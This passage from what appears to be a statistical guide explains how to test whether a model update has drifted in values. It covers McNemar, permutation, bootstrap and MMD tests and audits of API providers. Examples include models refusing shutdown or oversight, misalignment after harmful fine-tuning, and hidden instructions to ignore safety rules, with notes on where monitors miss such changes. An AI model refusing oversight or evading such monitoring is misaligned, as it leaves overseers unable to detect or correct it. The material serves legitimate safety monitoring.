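To use the formula, the developer needs estimates of ω² and σ² before the study begins. Miller recommends getting them from earlier data with many samples per item. Suppose the developer has ten answers to each of 20 honesty items from each of two recent versions. The variance of the answers within each item, averaged over items, estimates σ². Suppose this is 0.10 for each version, and the difference between the two versions' average scores on an item has a variance of 0.03 across items. Randomness in the answers accounts for 0.10/10 + 0.10/10 = 0.02 of that variance, and the remaining 0.01 estimates ω².

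These estimates are rough. If the differences are approximately normal, the variance estimated from 20 items will usually fall between about half and 1.7 times its true value, and the number of items the formula calls for will be wrong by the same factor. Qiu used pilots of various sizes to predict how much precision the mathematics test would lose if it drew on only 10 templates. The prediction errors ranged from −38% to +20% with 6 source questions, and from −12% to +16% with 15 to 24. Qiu therefore recommends at least 15 source questions, with several problems from each.

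That pilot took 2,560 model calls, more than the 1,600 of the evaluation it was meant to plan, so running one for a single study makes little sense. A weekly check can use the previous weeks' answers as its pilot, with no extra calls. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) similarly drew samples of different sizes from an earlier experiment and recomputed the results for each, to measure how the standard error changed with the size of the design. The prompts had changed since that experiment, and the paper acknowledges that it did not test whether the variances carried over.

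A plan based on pilot data from a null comparison leaves out the one term that extra samples can't reduce, because no item has drifted and ω² is zero. A pilot comparing two real versions may also understate ω² if the next drift is concentrated in fewer items. Suppose honesty falls by 6 points on average because one item in ten falls by 60 points and the rest don't move. Then ω² is about 0.032 instead of 0.01. The smallest detectable change rises from 6.3 to 7.3 points with 120 items and 4 samples each, and from 6.3 to 9.9 points with 30 items and 40 samples each. This is another reason to prefer more items over more samples per item.

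A test for drift should not skimp on items whose answers rarely vary, because the developer wants to catch changes on items the old version always passed. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes sampling every question a few times and then allocating the remaining samples in proportion to how much the answers to each question vary. This is efficient for measuring one model's average, but in a drift test it would give the steadiest items the fewest samples.

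Wang offers a rule of thumb for when there is no pilot. With one sample per item, the variance of the difference between two models is often close to p(1 − p), where p is one model's score. For honesty, the rule gives 0.13, while the variances assumed above give 0.21 because so much of the noise there comes from the answers themselves. The rule comes from tests with right and wrong answers, so it could be far off for values.

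### When the normal approximation fails

Everything so far assumes that the average drift over n items follows a normal curve. It may not when there are few items and the scores are near the ceiling.

In an extreme case, the reference version gives the aligned answer to all 30 items every time, and the developer draws one answer per item from the new version. The pilot variance is zero, so the formula wrongly implies that the test can detect any drift at all. A better calculation uses only the items on which the versions disagree. If nothing has changed systematically, each disagreement is equally likely to go either way. Five disagreements all in the same direction have a two-sided p-value of 0.0625, and six have 0.031. The test therefore can't detect drift at the 5% level unless at least six items change, and it reaches 80% power only when the true rate of aligned answers falls by about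 25 percentage points.

In the preprint *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) used this kind of calculation to revise a fairness test that had not yet been run on any model. One part of the test checks whether a model refuses a request about one group more often than the same request about another. The original plan called for 30 pairs of requests. If the model treated the two requests differently in 30% of pairs, only 9 pairs would be informative, and about 91% of those would have to go in the same direction for 80% power. They raised the number of pairs to 50, which lowers the required share to 84%. Even then, they note, the test detects only strong asymmetries.

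Simulation is easier for more complicated designs. The developer takes each item's aligned rate from the pilot, lowers the rates by the drift of interest, and has a computer draw the planned number of answers at random. The program then runs the test planned for the real data and records whether it raises an alarm. After 1,000 repetitions, the share that raised an alarm estimates the power, plus or minus about 2.5 points if the power is near 80%. Running the program again with no drift checks the false-alarm rate. The simulation can include rewordings, drift confined to a few items, or a judge that makes mistakes.

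*The Dice Roll Method* (2026), a protocol for auditing the brands that chatbots recommend, prefers simulation because its measures cluster at the lowest or highest values of their scales. The preprint says that a report from NIST, the US standards agency, also recommends estimating power by simulation when an evaluation's observations are dependent. Ready-made tools are available, but they make simplifying assumptions. For example, *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a free Python library whose simulation has a single setting for how much two models' difficult items overlap, and warns that the simulation's results are only indicative.

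Common confidence intervals are also less reliable in small studies. *Position: Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals With Fewer Than a Few Hundred Datapoints* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) tested intervals based on the central limit theorem, which justifies using the normal curve, on simulated evaluations with known true scores. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score 92.5% of the time, and they did worse with fewer questions. Bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data, also fell short. For a single model's rate, the paper recommends the Wilson interval, a standard correction that keeps a sensible width even when every answer is aligned. For two models tested on the same questions, it recommends a Bayesian interval, which combines the data with a broad starting assumption about both scores.

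Intervals that are too narrow exclude zero too often, so a test raises more false alarms and looks more powerful than it is. How badly this affects the weekly check is uncertain. Bowyer and colleagues simulated one yes-or-no answer per question in their paired comparisons, and averages over several samples should be closer to a normal distribution. Kaplan's null comparisons, with 30 or 35 items each, produced no excess of false alarms. With only 15 items, as a minor dimension might have, or with a reference version at 99%, a simulation is the safer guide.

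### Choosing the drift worth detecting

The developer has to choose δ by judgment, since no formula supplies it. It should be the smallest drift that would change what the developer does, such as holding back the update or having someone read the answers. One way to choose it is to convert percentage points into a number of incidents. If 2,000 users a day ask the assistant to stop partway through a task, and the test items resemble those requests, a 5-point fall in acceptance means 100 more refusals a day. The developer can then decide whether that would be tolerable for a week. The tolerable drift can be different for oversight than for humour.

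Drifts with a known cause are another guide to how small a change a design should be able to detect. With reasoning turned off, Kaplan's Qwen became 5 points less aligned on self-interest when a quarter of its medical training data was harmful, and 15 points less when half was. A design that can detect only drifts of 12 points or more would probably have missed the first drift and caught the second. This is a rough guide, because the same share of harmful data could cause a different amount of drift in another model or with another kind of harmful data.

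If the judge's errors shrink a true fall of 10 points to a measured 8, as in the earlier example, the developer who cares about a 10-point fall has to plan to detect an 8-point one, which takes 56% more items.

Detecting a measured drift of 5 points on the honesty dimension takes 189 items with 4 samples each. Doing this for all twelve dimensions, with fresh answers from both versions, would take about 18,000 answers a week instead of the present 3,600. If that is too many, the developer can keep the 5-point target for the two or three dimensions that matter most and detect only larger drifts on the rest. The developer shouldn't start from the budget, find that it is only enough to detect a 12-point drift, and then decide that 12 points is the smallest drift worth detecting.

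### Power calculated after the result

When a test finds no significant drift, people sometimes calculate its power afterwards by treating the observed drift as the true drift. This "observed power" adds no information because it depends only on the p-value. A result with p = 0.05 is 1.96 standard errors from zero. If the true drift were that size, half of all repeat studies would reach significance, so the observed power is 50%. It is 27% for p = 0.18, as in the oversight example, and 10% for p = 0.5. Because every non-significant result has an observed power below about 50%, a developer who uses it can always say the test was too weak, even if the study had thousands of items and the true drift was zero.

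*Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (2025), which compares language models as raters of counselling sessions, reports such figures as diagnostics and draws no conclusions from them. The 27% at the start of this section is different, even though the number is the same, because it was calculated for a 4-point fall, which the developer could have asked about before collecting any data.

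Calculating the minimum detectable drift after the study is also legitimate, because it uses the study's standard error rather than the observed drift. The confidence interval is more useful, because it shows which sizes of drift are compatible with the data.

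## Testing one value dimension between two versions

The choice of test depends on how the answers are scored. A judge may give each item one yes or no, a grade, or several verdicts that the developer averages. In every case, the developer first pairs the two versions' scores on each item, because the item is the independent unit.

### One yes-or-no answer per item

Suppose the developer has expanded the honesty test to 200 items and draws one answer to each from both versions. The reference version gives the aligned answer on 170 items and the new version on 155:

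| | New version aligned | New version misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| Reference aligned | 146 | 24 |
| Reference misaligned | 9 | 21 |

The versions received the same verdict on 167 items. Those items don't show which version is more honest, so the test that the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947 ignores them. It uses the other 33, of which 24 got worse and 9 got better. If the update changed nothing, each of the 33 was equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The chance of 24 or more heads in 33 tosses is

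[C(33,24) + C(33,25) + … + C(33,33)] / 2³³ ≈ 0.0068,

where C(33,24) is the number of ways to choose 24 items out of 33. Doubling this, to include equally uneven splits in the other direction, gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.0135, so the test raises an alarm. A test that treated 170 out of 200 and 155 out of 200 as unrelated samples would give 0.055 and stay silent.

This reasoning holds even though the answers are random. *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a preprint that applies the same coin-toss test to a model before and after an edit to its parameters, notes that rerunning an unchanged model also changes some answers. One changed answer is therefore no evidence that the edit had an effect, but if it had none, changes should be equally common in both directions.

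McNemar's original version avoided the long sum by comparing (24 − 9)²/33 ≈ 6.8 with a chi-square distribution, which gives a p-value of 0.009. Computers have made that shortcut unnecessary. The exact test raises slightly fewer false alarms than its stated level allows, because the p-value can only take certain values. With 33 disagreements, a 23–10 split has a p-value of 0.035 and a 22–11 split has 0.08, so a test at the 5% level has a false-alarm rate of 3.5%.

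The p-value also doesn't measure the size of the drift. If the versions had agreed on 1,670 items instead of 167, the p-value would still be 0.0135, but honesty would have fallen by only 0.9 percentage points instead of 7.5. The developer should report the 7.5-point fall with its confidence interval, which is 2 to 13 points.

### McNemar's test on 25,000 questions

*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, ICLR 2026) uses McNemar's test to check whether more efficient ways of running a model make it less accurate. Most of the methods tested store some of the model's numbers at lower precision. The paper looks only for losses in accuracy, so its test is one-sided. It counts the questions that only the original model got right, and the p-value is the probability that coin tosses would produce at least that many. The honesty example would have a p-value of 0.0068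 under this test.

The experiments covered variants of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Llama 3.3 70B Instruct and Mistral Small 3.1, plus a pruned version of the base Llama 3.1 8B. The six benchmarks had 25,282 questions in all: BBH and MuSR (reasoning), GPQA (science), IFEval (following instructions), MMLU-Pro (knowledge across many subjects) and MATH. The 70B model was not tested on MATH because the scoring software misread its answers.

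Their null comparisons used four setups that in theory should not change the small Llama's answers, such as a plain rerun or a different graphics card. Between 1.3% and 2.8% of verdicts changed anyway, but in each setup slightly more improved than worsened, and no test raised an alarm. The balance between worsened and improved verdicts was more informative than the number that changed. One low-precision version changed 8.7% of verdicts, with 1,095 getting worse and 1,106 better. Another, which stored the model's running record of the text in 8-bit numbers, changed 9.0%, with 1,241 getting worse and 1,042 better, a loss of 0.8 points (p ≈ 0.00002).

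The paper claims that its tests can confidently attribute even a 0.3% loss of accuracy to real degradation. The evidence comes from the 70B Llama with the same 8-bit storage, where 453 verdicts got worse and 395 got better, a loss of 0.29 points with a one-sided p-value of 0.025. "Confidently" seems too strong, because a two-sided test would give 0.0503, just over the usual cut-off, and the paper reports tests of 13 variants that could have lost accuracy. The evidence is much stronger for another version of the same model, which lost 0.6 points with a p-value of about 0.00001.

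Kübler and colleagues combine the benchmarks in three ways:

- The pooled test adds up the changes from all benchmarks and runs McNemar's test once, so large benchmarks count for more.
- The max-drop test takes the benchmark with the largest fall relative to its noise. It then simulates coin tosses for every benchmark to see how large the largest fall would be by chance.
- Fisher's method computes −2 times the sum of the logarithms of the separate p-values, and compares the result with a chi-square distribution that has two degrees of freedom per benchmark.

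In the paper's simulations, pooling was the most powerful method when every benchmark declined slightly, and max-drop was the most powerful when only one declined. Fisher's method came between them. The choice of method can change the result. For one version of the small Llama, pooling gave a p-value of 0.21 while the other two gave 0.01, mostly because 17 answers on GPQA got worse and only 4 got better. The paper's rule is to raise an alarm if any of the three p-values is below 0.05. This guarantees only that the false-alarm rate is at most 15%, although the simulated rate was lower.

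### Several answers per item, or grades

The weekly assistant answers each item five times, but the developer can't enter those answers into McNemar's test as if they came from five different items. Kübler and colleagues point out that even identical reruns would then shrink the p-value. If six items got worse and three got better, the p-value is 0.51, but counting the same results ten times lowers it to about 0.002.

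Alseelawi and Aljumaily plan to ask for three answers to each request and count the majority verdict, which keeps McNemar's test usable but loses some detail. With five answers per item, for example, a drop from five aligned answers to three counts as no change. It is usually better to average the answers to each item and use a sign-flip permutation test.

Take six oversight items whose aligned rates changed by −40, −20, −20, −20, 0 and +20 points. If the update had no effect, the labels "old" and "new" are interchangeable on every item, and swapping them reverses the sign of that item's change. The test works as follows:

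1. Compute the average change, here −13.3 points.
2. Keep the size of each change but give it a random sign, and compute the average again.
3. Repeat this for every possible pattern of signs, or for a large random selection of them.
4. The p-value is the share of patterns whose average is at least as far from zero as the real one.

Six items have 64 sign patterns. Of these, 20 give an average at least 13.3 points from zero, so the p-value is 0.31. The library that Chandrahas describes checks every pattern for up to 12 items. Thirty items have more than a billion patterns, so a program draws perhaps 10,000 at random. It then adds one to both the number of extreme patterns and the number of draws before dividing the first by the second, because a finite number of draws can't justify a p-value of zero. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a preprint on how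 narrow harmful training spreads to other behaviour, uses this rule, and its smallest possible p-value is about 0.0001. When there are few distinct rearrangements, the preprint relies mainly on a minimum effect size fixed in advance and treats the permutation test as supporting evidence.

For yes-or-no scores, the sign-flip test and McNemar's test give nearly the same p-values, which differed by less than 0.001 in a check by Kübler and colleagues. For finer scores, the sign-flip test can be far more sensitive. When they graded a low-precision Llama's TruthfulQA answers by word overlap with correct answers, the sign-flip test gave a p-value of 0.00001. Counting only which version did better on each question gave 0.02, and converting the scores to pass or fail gave 0.04.

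A finer scale helps only if the scores spread out over it. In Kaplan's drift study, 97% of the replies from the Qwen model trained on correct advice got the top grade of 7, so the seven-point judge added little to the yes-or-no classifier.

The sign-flip test keeps its stated false-alarm rate, however few the items, when the update has not changed the model's behavior on any of them. But it can mislead about the average when drift is lopsided. Suppose acceptance of oversight falls by 45 points on one item in ten and rises by 5 points on the rest, so that the average drift over all possible items is zero. About 18% of the time, a set of 30 items will include at most one of the bad ones, and the test will then show a significant improvement, if we ignore randomness in the answers. The model would indeed have changed, but the developer could mistake a version with a serious new fault for a better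 one.

### Resampling the items

The sign-flip test gives a p-value but no range of plausible drifts. The item bootstrap, the method behind Kaplan's intervals, gives one. The program draws six times from the six oversight items, with repeats allowed, and averages the results. One draw might be −20, −20, +20, −40, 0 and −40, which average −16.7. After 10,000 draws, the middle 95% of the averages runs from −27 to +3 points. The interval includes zero, but showing that drift is negligible would require an equivalence test.

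The same resampling can produce a p-value. In the version Chandrahas describes, the program first shifts the differences so that they average zero. It then counts how often a resampled average is at least as far from zero as the observed average.

The bootstrap allows for items that changed between versions, but it assumes that the items at hand resemble the ones the developer might have written. Six items are too few to support that assumption. A t-interval, which widens to allow for a small sample, would run from −35 to +8. The bootstrap also fails when both versions pass every item every time. Every resample then gives a drift of exactly zero, so the interval has no width, even though 30 items are too few to rule out a small drift.

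### When the average stays still

An update can make a model more extreme in both directions without moving its average. Suppose a judge grades how far the assistant defers to a user's opinion, from 1 (always contradicts) to 7 (always agrees), and the developer grades answers to 100 items from each version:

| Grade | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version (%) | 0 | 0 | 20 | 60 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
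| New version (%) | 20 | 0 | 10 | 40 | 10 | 0 | 20 |
| Gap between running totals (points) | 20 | 20 | 10 | −10 | −20 | −20 | 0 |

Both versions average exactly 4, so there is no difference in means to detect, however many answers are tested. But the new version contradicts some users outright and flatters others.

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is the largest gap between the running totals, here 0.20. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) gives 1.36 as the usual constant for a 5% test. With n independent answers per version, the threshold is 1.36 × √(2/n), or 0.19 for 100 answers per version, so this change is only just large enough to be flagged.

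The Wasserstein distance adds up all the gaps, ignoring their signs. The total here is 1.00, so grades have to move by one point on average to turn one distribution into the other. If the new extremes were 2 and 6 instead of 1 and 7, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic would still be 0.20, but the Wasserstein distance would be 0.60. For answers with no natural order, such as supporting, opposing or staying neutral, *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) uses total variation, the smallest share of answers that would have to change category.

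*Synthetic Fluency and Epistemic Offloading in Undergraduate Mathematics* (2025) applies the same sum to homework and exam marks, to distinguish a general fall in marks from a class that has split in two. It also describes the Wasserstein distance as robust to ceiling effects, unlike a difference in means, but that can't be true in general, because the two are equal when all the gaps have the same sign. If the reference version always scores 7, the new version can only score the same or lower, so the Wasserstein distance adds nothing to the difference in means. With yes-or-no scores, both statistics reduce to the difference in rates.

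Neither statistic can be negative, so two samples from an unchanged model will almost always show some distance. *UnpredictaBench* (2026), a benchmark of how well models produce random values, corrects for this by pooling the two samples, splitting them at random 999 times and subtracting the average distance between the halves. In the example, that average would be about 0.23, leaving an excess of 0.77. If each item has several answers, the program should instead swap the two versions' full sets of answers, item by item. Permutation also handles tied grades, which the 1.36 threshold doesn't account for. *Large Language Models Are Bad Dice Players* (2026) avoids ties by using the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test only for continuous outputs and a chi-square test for discrete ones.

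Tests that look for any change of shape have less power to detect a plain shift than a test of the mean. If some of the reference version's grades drop by one point, a test of the mean with 100 independent answers per version reaches its threshold when about 19% of them drop. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test with its standard threshold needs about 32%, so it would take nearly three times as many answers to find the same shift as the test of the mean. A permutation threshold lowers these figures to about 23% and roughly one and a half times as many answers. The Wasserstein distance loses much less power here because it equals the difference in means when all the changes are in the same direction.

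Both comparisons also miss changes that cancel between items. If one item falls from 7 to 1 and another rises from 1 to 7, the overall distribution stays the same. To detect this, the developer can average the item changes, ignoring their signs. To test this average, the program pools the ten answers to each item, randomly assigns five to each version and recomputes the average, repeating the process many times. Flipping signs would not work as a test here because it would leave the average unchanged.

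### From accuracy to values

The pairing and the coin-toss argument work for values as they do for accuracy, but the one-sided design often doesn't. A less accurate model is always worse, whereas an assistant can become too deferential or too stubborn, and can refuse too much or too little. A one-sided test for a fall will never detect a rise, however large. Such a test is reasonable when the developer has named the harmful direction in advance, as with acceptance of oversight. Choosing the direction after seeing the data doubles the false-alarm rate from 5% to 10%. Alseelawi and Aljumaily use a one-sided test for whether models refuse requests in Iraqi dialect more often than in standard Arabic, a difference their earlier work had suggested. They use a two-sided test for whether a model refuses one social group's requests more than another's.

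A value score also depends on the tester's categories, because values have no answer key like the one used to identify errors in the accuracy study. Kaplan counts conditional acceptance of oversight as not aligned, so a model that moved from conditional acceptance to flat refusal would get the same score. On Kaplan's yes-or-no classifier, Llama's refusals fell by 19 points after harmless medical training, but the graded judge rated its replies to harmful requests 0.46 points higher than before. Some of that may be noise, but refusing a request and giving a well-aligned reply are different, and the developer has to choose which to measure because no test can determine that.

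Dropping questions on which the verdict on the original model's answer never changes across repeated runs, as the accuracy study suggests, would be risky in a value test. Kübler and colleagues ran the small Llama ten times on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro and found 5,604 such questions. Dropping them nearly halves the computation and, in two low-precision versions, kept 86% and 89% of the changed verdicts. The lost changes were on questions where the original model had been perfectly consistent. In a value test, those could include an assistant's first refusals to be shut down.

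The choice of test depends on the kind of score and on the change the developer is looking for:

| Score | Test | Assumption | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| One yes-or-no answer per item | Exact McNemar | With no drift, an item that changes is equally likely to get better or worse | Someone enters repeated answers as separate items |
| Average of several answers, or a grade | Sign-flip permutation | With no drift, the version labels are interchangeable on every item | A few large falls are missing from the item set, and the rest look like an improvement |
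| The same, when the developer wants a range | Item bootstrap | The items resemble those the developer might have written | The interval is too narrow with few items, or has no width at the ceiling |
| Grades that may spread out | Kolmogorov-Smirnov or Wasserstein, with permuted labels | With no drift, the version labels are interchangeable on every item | Opposite changes on different items cancel; Kolmogorov-Smirnov is also weak against a plain shift |
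| Categories with no order | Total variation, with permuted labels | With no drift, the version labels are interchangeable on every item | A harmless change of category counts as much as a dangerous one |

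## Testing the whole output distribution for any change

Every test in the previous section starts from a score, so it can only detect changes in what the judge scores. If an assistant starts to flatter its users and no item covers flattery, all twelve scores may stay the same. An omnibus test checks for any difference between two distributions, and a tester can apply it directly to the text of the answers.

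Testing the whole output distribution is difficult because a model can give so many different answers. Llama 3 picks each token (a word or part of a word) from a vocabulary of 128,256, so there are far more possible 250-token answers than any sample could cover. Two sets of long answers from the same unchanged model may not share a single answer. Counting how often each answer appears is therefore no use, so many omnibus tests instead measure how similar pairs of answers are.

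### Maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel is a function k that gives a similarity for any two answers. If two versions behave alike, answers from different versions should be as similar to each other as answers from the same version. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which Gretton and colleagues developed into a two-sample test in 2012, measures how far this fails. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, applied it to language models. Its square is

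MMD² = E[k(old, old′)] + E[k(new, new′)] − 2 E[k(old, new)],

where E is the average over randomly drawn answers, and old and old′ are two separate answers from the old version.

Take one oversight item with five answers from each version, which the judge sorts into three categories:

| | Accepts | Accepts with conditions | Refuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference version | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| New version | 1 | 1 | 3 |

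Let the kernel be 1 for two answers in the same category and 0 otherwise. The reference version's answers form 10 pairs, of which 6 match, for an average of 0.6. The new version's form 10 pairs, of which 3 match, for an average of 0.3. Of the 25 pairs with one answer from each version, 4 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 5 match, for an average of 0.2. The estimate is

0.6 + 0.3 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.5.

To get the p-value, a program pools the ten answers, splits them into two groups of five in every possible way, and recalculates the estimate each time. Of the 252 splits, 22 give an estimate of 0.5 or more, so the p-value is 22/252, or 0.087, and one item isn't enough to raise an alarm.

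Some studies use a simpler estimate. *AgentProv* (2026), a preprint on auditing which tools a model chooses, adds up the squared differences between the category frequencies, which gives 0.6² + 0² + 0.6² = 0.72 here. This estimate counts each answer as matching itself, so it is above zero on average even when the model has not changed. Gao and colleagues' estimate averages zero in that case and is sometimes negative. With a kernel like this one, MMD² grows with the square of the drift. If 5% of answers move from acceptance to refusal, MMD² is only about 0.005, so the developer can't read it as percentage points.

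With 30 items, the kernel compares only answers to the same item, and the program shuffles answers within each item. Repeated answers can count separately here, unlike in a test of average drift. Under the null hypothesis, both versions have the same distribution on each of these items, so either version was equally likely to have produced any given answer. A rejection therefore applies only to these 30 items, not to others the developer might have written.

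### What the kernel counts as a difference

An exact-match kernel treats "I will stop now.", "Sure, stopping now." and "I will not stop now." as three different replies to a shutdown notice. With unlimited data it would detect any change, but long answers almost never match exactly. If no two answers match, the estimate is zero for the real data and for every shuffle, so the test cannot detect a change.

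A Hamming kernel counts the positions at which two texts have the same character or token. It makes better use of small samples, but it rates the first reply as more similar to the refusal (eight matching positions) than to the other acceptance (two). Gao and colleagues also tried a kernel that counts shared strings wherever they occur, which takes much more computation.

Word overlap has a similar weakness. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) compares repeated answers by the words they share and describes the result as a conservative lower bound on behavioural drift, but also acknowledges that such measures can flag harmless paraphrases. The result isn't a lower bound if it can overstate drift, and the example shows that it can understate drift too.

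An embedding kernel uses another model to turn each text into a vector, a list of numbers meant to capture its content. *Open CDLM* (2026), a benchmark for text generators, then applies a Gaussian kernel, which is close to 1 for nearby vectors and falls towards 0 with distance. It sets the scale for what counts as near using the median distance between texts in a separate collection, so the scale doesn't depend on the texts under test. Paraphrasing affects embeddings less than character matching, but a reply that agrees to stop and one that refuses may still have similar vectors because both are about stopping.

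*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, ICML 2025) uses embeddings in a slightly different test. The test measures how much the distribution of similarities between pairs of reference answers differs from the distribution of similarities between reference answers and new ones. Shuffling the answers gives the p-value. In one experiment, GPT-4 answered a healthcare question with and without an instruction to play a role. The answers changed significantly when it played a comedian or a reviewer of scientific papers, but not when it played a child, a robot from the future or any of the four medical roles.

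When Rauba and colleagues replaced GPT-4 with other models, only two, SmolLM and Llama 3.1, gave significantly different answers. Since all the replacements were different models, the other results show that the test had limited sensitivity with that number of answers and that similarity measure. They interpret a non-significant result as no shift detectable with the chosen similarity measure, which is a weaker claim than no change.

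Their test also omits one of the three terms in MMD, the similarity among the new version's own answers. Suppose the reference version accepts being stopped half the time, the new version always refuses, and the similarity measure separates only acceptance from refusal. Two reference answers match half the time, and so do a reference answer and a new one, so the two lists of similarities have the same distribution and the test misses the change. MMD would detect it because two new answers always match, which gives 0.5 + 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.5 instead of 0.

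A category kernel, like the one in the worked example, uses just the judge's label. It is the only one of these kernels that ties the test directly to a value, but it can't detect a change that the labels don't record, which is the limitation the test was meant to avoid.

### Training a classifier to tell the versions apart

A classifier two-sample test doesn't need a kernel, because it learns from the data which features separate the versions:

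1. Label each answer with the version that wrote it.
2. Train a classifier to predict the label, using the answers to half of the items.
3. Have it predict the labels for the other half.
4. Compare its accuracy with 50%, the accuracy expected from guessing.

The held-out answers played no part in the training, so a program can shuffle their labels within each item to find how much accuracy luck alone would produce. It doesn't have to retrain the classifier. (Richter and colleagues use a sequential relative of this test, built for repeated checks.)

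In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, a preprint on whether companies serve the models they advertise, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether classifiers could distinguish models' answers from those of quantised versions, which store the models' numbers at lower precision to save money. They compared four models with two 8-bit versions of each, using 10,000 training answers and 1,000 held-out answers per version. Four kinds of classifier gave 32 accuracies, all between 48.7% and 51.7%. None was significantly above chance, because a one-sided test at the 5% level with 2,000 held-out answers requires an accuracy of about 51.8%. An earlier study they cite, which used the same kind of classifier, distinguished unrelated models with about 98% accuracy and larger from smaller models in one family with about 80%.

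These tests therefore seem to need a fairly visible change in style, which limits their power. This is also a weakness when testing for value drift, because the classifier will use whatever cue is easiest. If the new version writes longer answers or more bullet points, the classifier may rely on that difference and learn nothing about honesty. However, the developer can often identify the cue by reading the answers that the classifier labeled most confidently.

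### Auditing companies that serve open models

Many companies sell access to open models such as Llama, and a company might quantise or otherwise alter a model without telling its customers. In Model Equality Testing, Gao and colleagues tested for this by comparing a company's answers with answers from the weights (the model's learned numbers) that Meta published.

The researchers first ran the tests on five models that they had altered themselves. Each test used 25 prompts, all snippets from Wikipedia in five languages, and the model had to continue each one for up to 50 tokens. The Hamming kernel did best. With an average of ten answers per prompt, or 250 from each version of the model, its median power was 77.4% across several levels of quantisation and a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written. It detected the mildest alteration, 16-bit storage, much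 less often.

The team also fine-tuned a small Llama 3 on 1,000 examples. After 42 training steps, the test detected the change more than half the time, even when the training examples were code and the test prompts still came from Wikipedia. Such a test could therefore raise an alarm after a weekly update unrelated to values, even if no prompt resembled the new training data.

In the summer of 2024 they audited 31 services from nine companies. They accepted both the full-precision and 16-bit versions of a model as legitimate, so a single test rejected a service only if its answers differed from both at the 1% level. They repeated each test ten times and flagged the service if at least half of the repeats rejected it. They flagged 11 of the 31, and each audit cost less than a dollar.

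Some differences were large. One company's small Llama 3 was about as far from the published version as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, with an MMD² of 0.03 in both cases. But that company's sample answers read normally and mainly seemed less varied, which a change in sampling settings could produce. On programming problems, the distance between two services explained only about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. So distance in text is a rough guide even to changes in competence, and the study didn't compare it with changes in values.

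### Ranks instead of pairs

An auditor who can run the reference model locally can learn more from each of the company's answers. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compares one answer per prompt from the company with 100 from the reference model. The method scores each answer by how far down the reference model's list of likely next tokens the answer's tokens tend to fall. If the company's answer scores higher than 37 of the 100 reference answers, its rank is 0.37. An unchanged model should produce ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 over many prompts, and the Cramér–von Mises test measures how far the ranks depart from that.

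They assumed that a dishonest company might send only some requests to the altered model. The table shows each test's power averaged over all possible shares, from none of the requests to all of them, with 100 requests to the company per test:

| Alteration | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, 4-bit | 64% | 63% |
| Mistral, 4-bit | 59% | 50% |
| Gemma, 4-bit | 39% | 21% |
| Llama, 8-bit | 13% | 16% |
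| Mistral, 8-bit | 5% | 9% |
| Gemma, 8-bit | 5% | 4% |
| Hidden instructions to ignore safety rules | 86–90% | 75–82% |

A test that rejected only by chance would score about 5%, so neither method was much use for detecting 8-bit Gemma or Mistral. The comparison also somewhat favours the rank test, because both methods sent the company 100 requests, but the rank test drew 10,000 answers from the reference model while MMD used ten for each of ten prompts. An auditor with a spare graphics card can easily generate the extra answers, but someone who can't run the reference model doesn't have that advantage.

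The hidden instructions matter most for values, and they were easy to detect. Zhu and colleagues also fine-tuned two models on 500 examples of either ordinary instructions or harmful answers. The rank test detected changes within the first pass through the data in both cases. A developer who saw only the alarm wouldn't know which kind of training had caused it.

### One letter, one token

Small changes in a model's output distribution are easier to detect from token probabilities than from sampled answers. If the chance that a model starts its answer with "Yes" falls from 62% to 60%, detecting the drop from answers alone takes about 9,000 answers from each version for 80% power. Some services report the log probabilities of likely tokens, which can show the same change after a few requests.

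Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", ask for one token in reply and record the log probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the researchers repeat the request ten times for each version. The test statistic is the average, over tokens, of the absolute difference between the two versions' mean log probabilities. They compute the p-value by shuffling the requests between the two versions.

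They tested it on 58 altered copies of each of five small models. The alterations included fine-tuning, added noise and deleted parameters, each at a range of strengths. They report the AUC, which is the probability that an altered model produces a larger test statistic than an unaltered one, with 0.5 equivalent to guessing. The AUC was 0.915 for log probabilities, 0.878 for a quiz of 100 algebra questions and 0.670 for the MMD test. The intervals for the first two overlap widely, so log probabilities may not be more accurate than the quiz, but they cost far less. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks for a year would cost $0.14 with log probabilities, $146 with MMD and $332 with the quiz.

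The paper claims to detect a single step of fine-tuning at a thousandth of the cost of earlier methods. The cost ratio is right for MMD, and the single-step claim holds for ordinary fine-tuning, which adjusts all of a model's parameters. Every method struggled with LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters. A step isn't a fixed amount of change, and in the smallest model one LoRA step moved the parameters about 3,000 times less than one ordinary step.

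Chauvin and colleagues also monitored 189 services every hour for over four months and found 37 suspected changes. They set a strict threshold but could not check the results. Of four companies they asked about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two said they could not share details. In at least one case, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text attached to the tokens changed, probably because of a superficial edit to the software that converts tokens into text. The method also works only on services that report log probabilities, and only 23% of the working services on OpenRouter, a large gateway to AI models, did so.

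### Missed substitutions and honest differences

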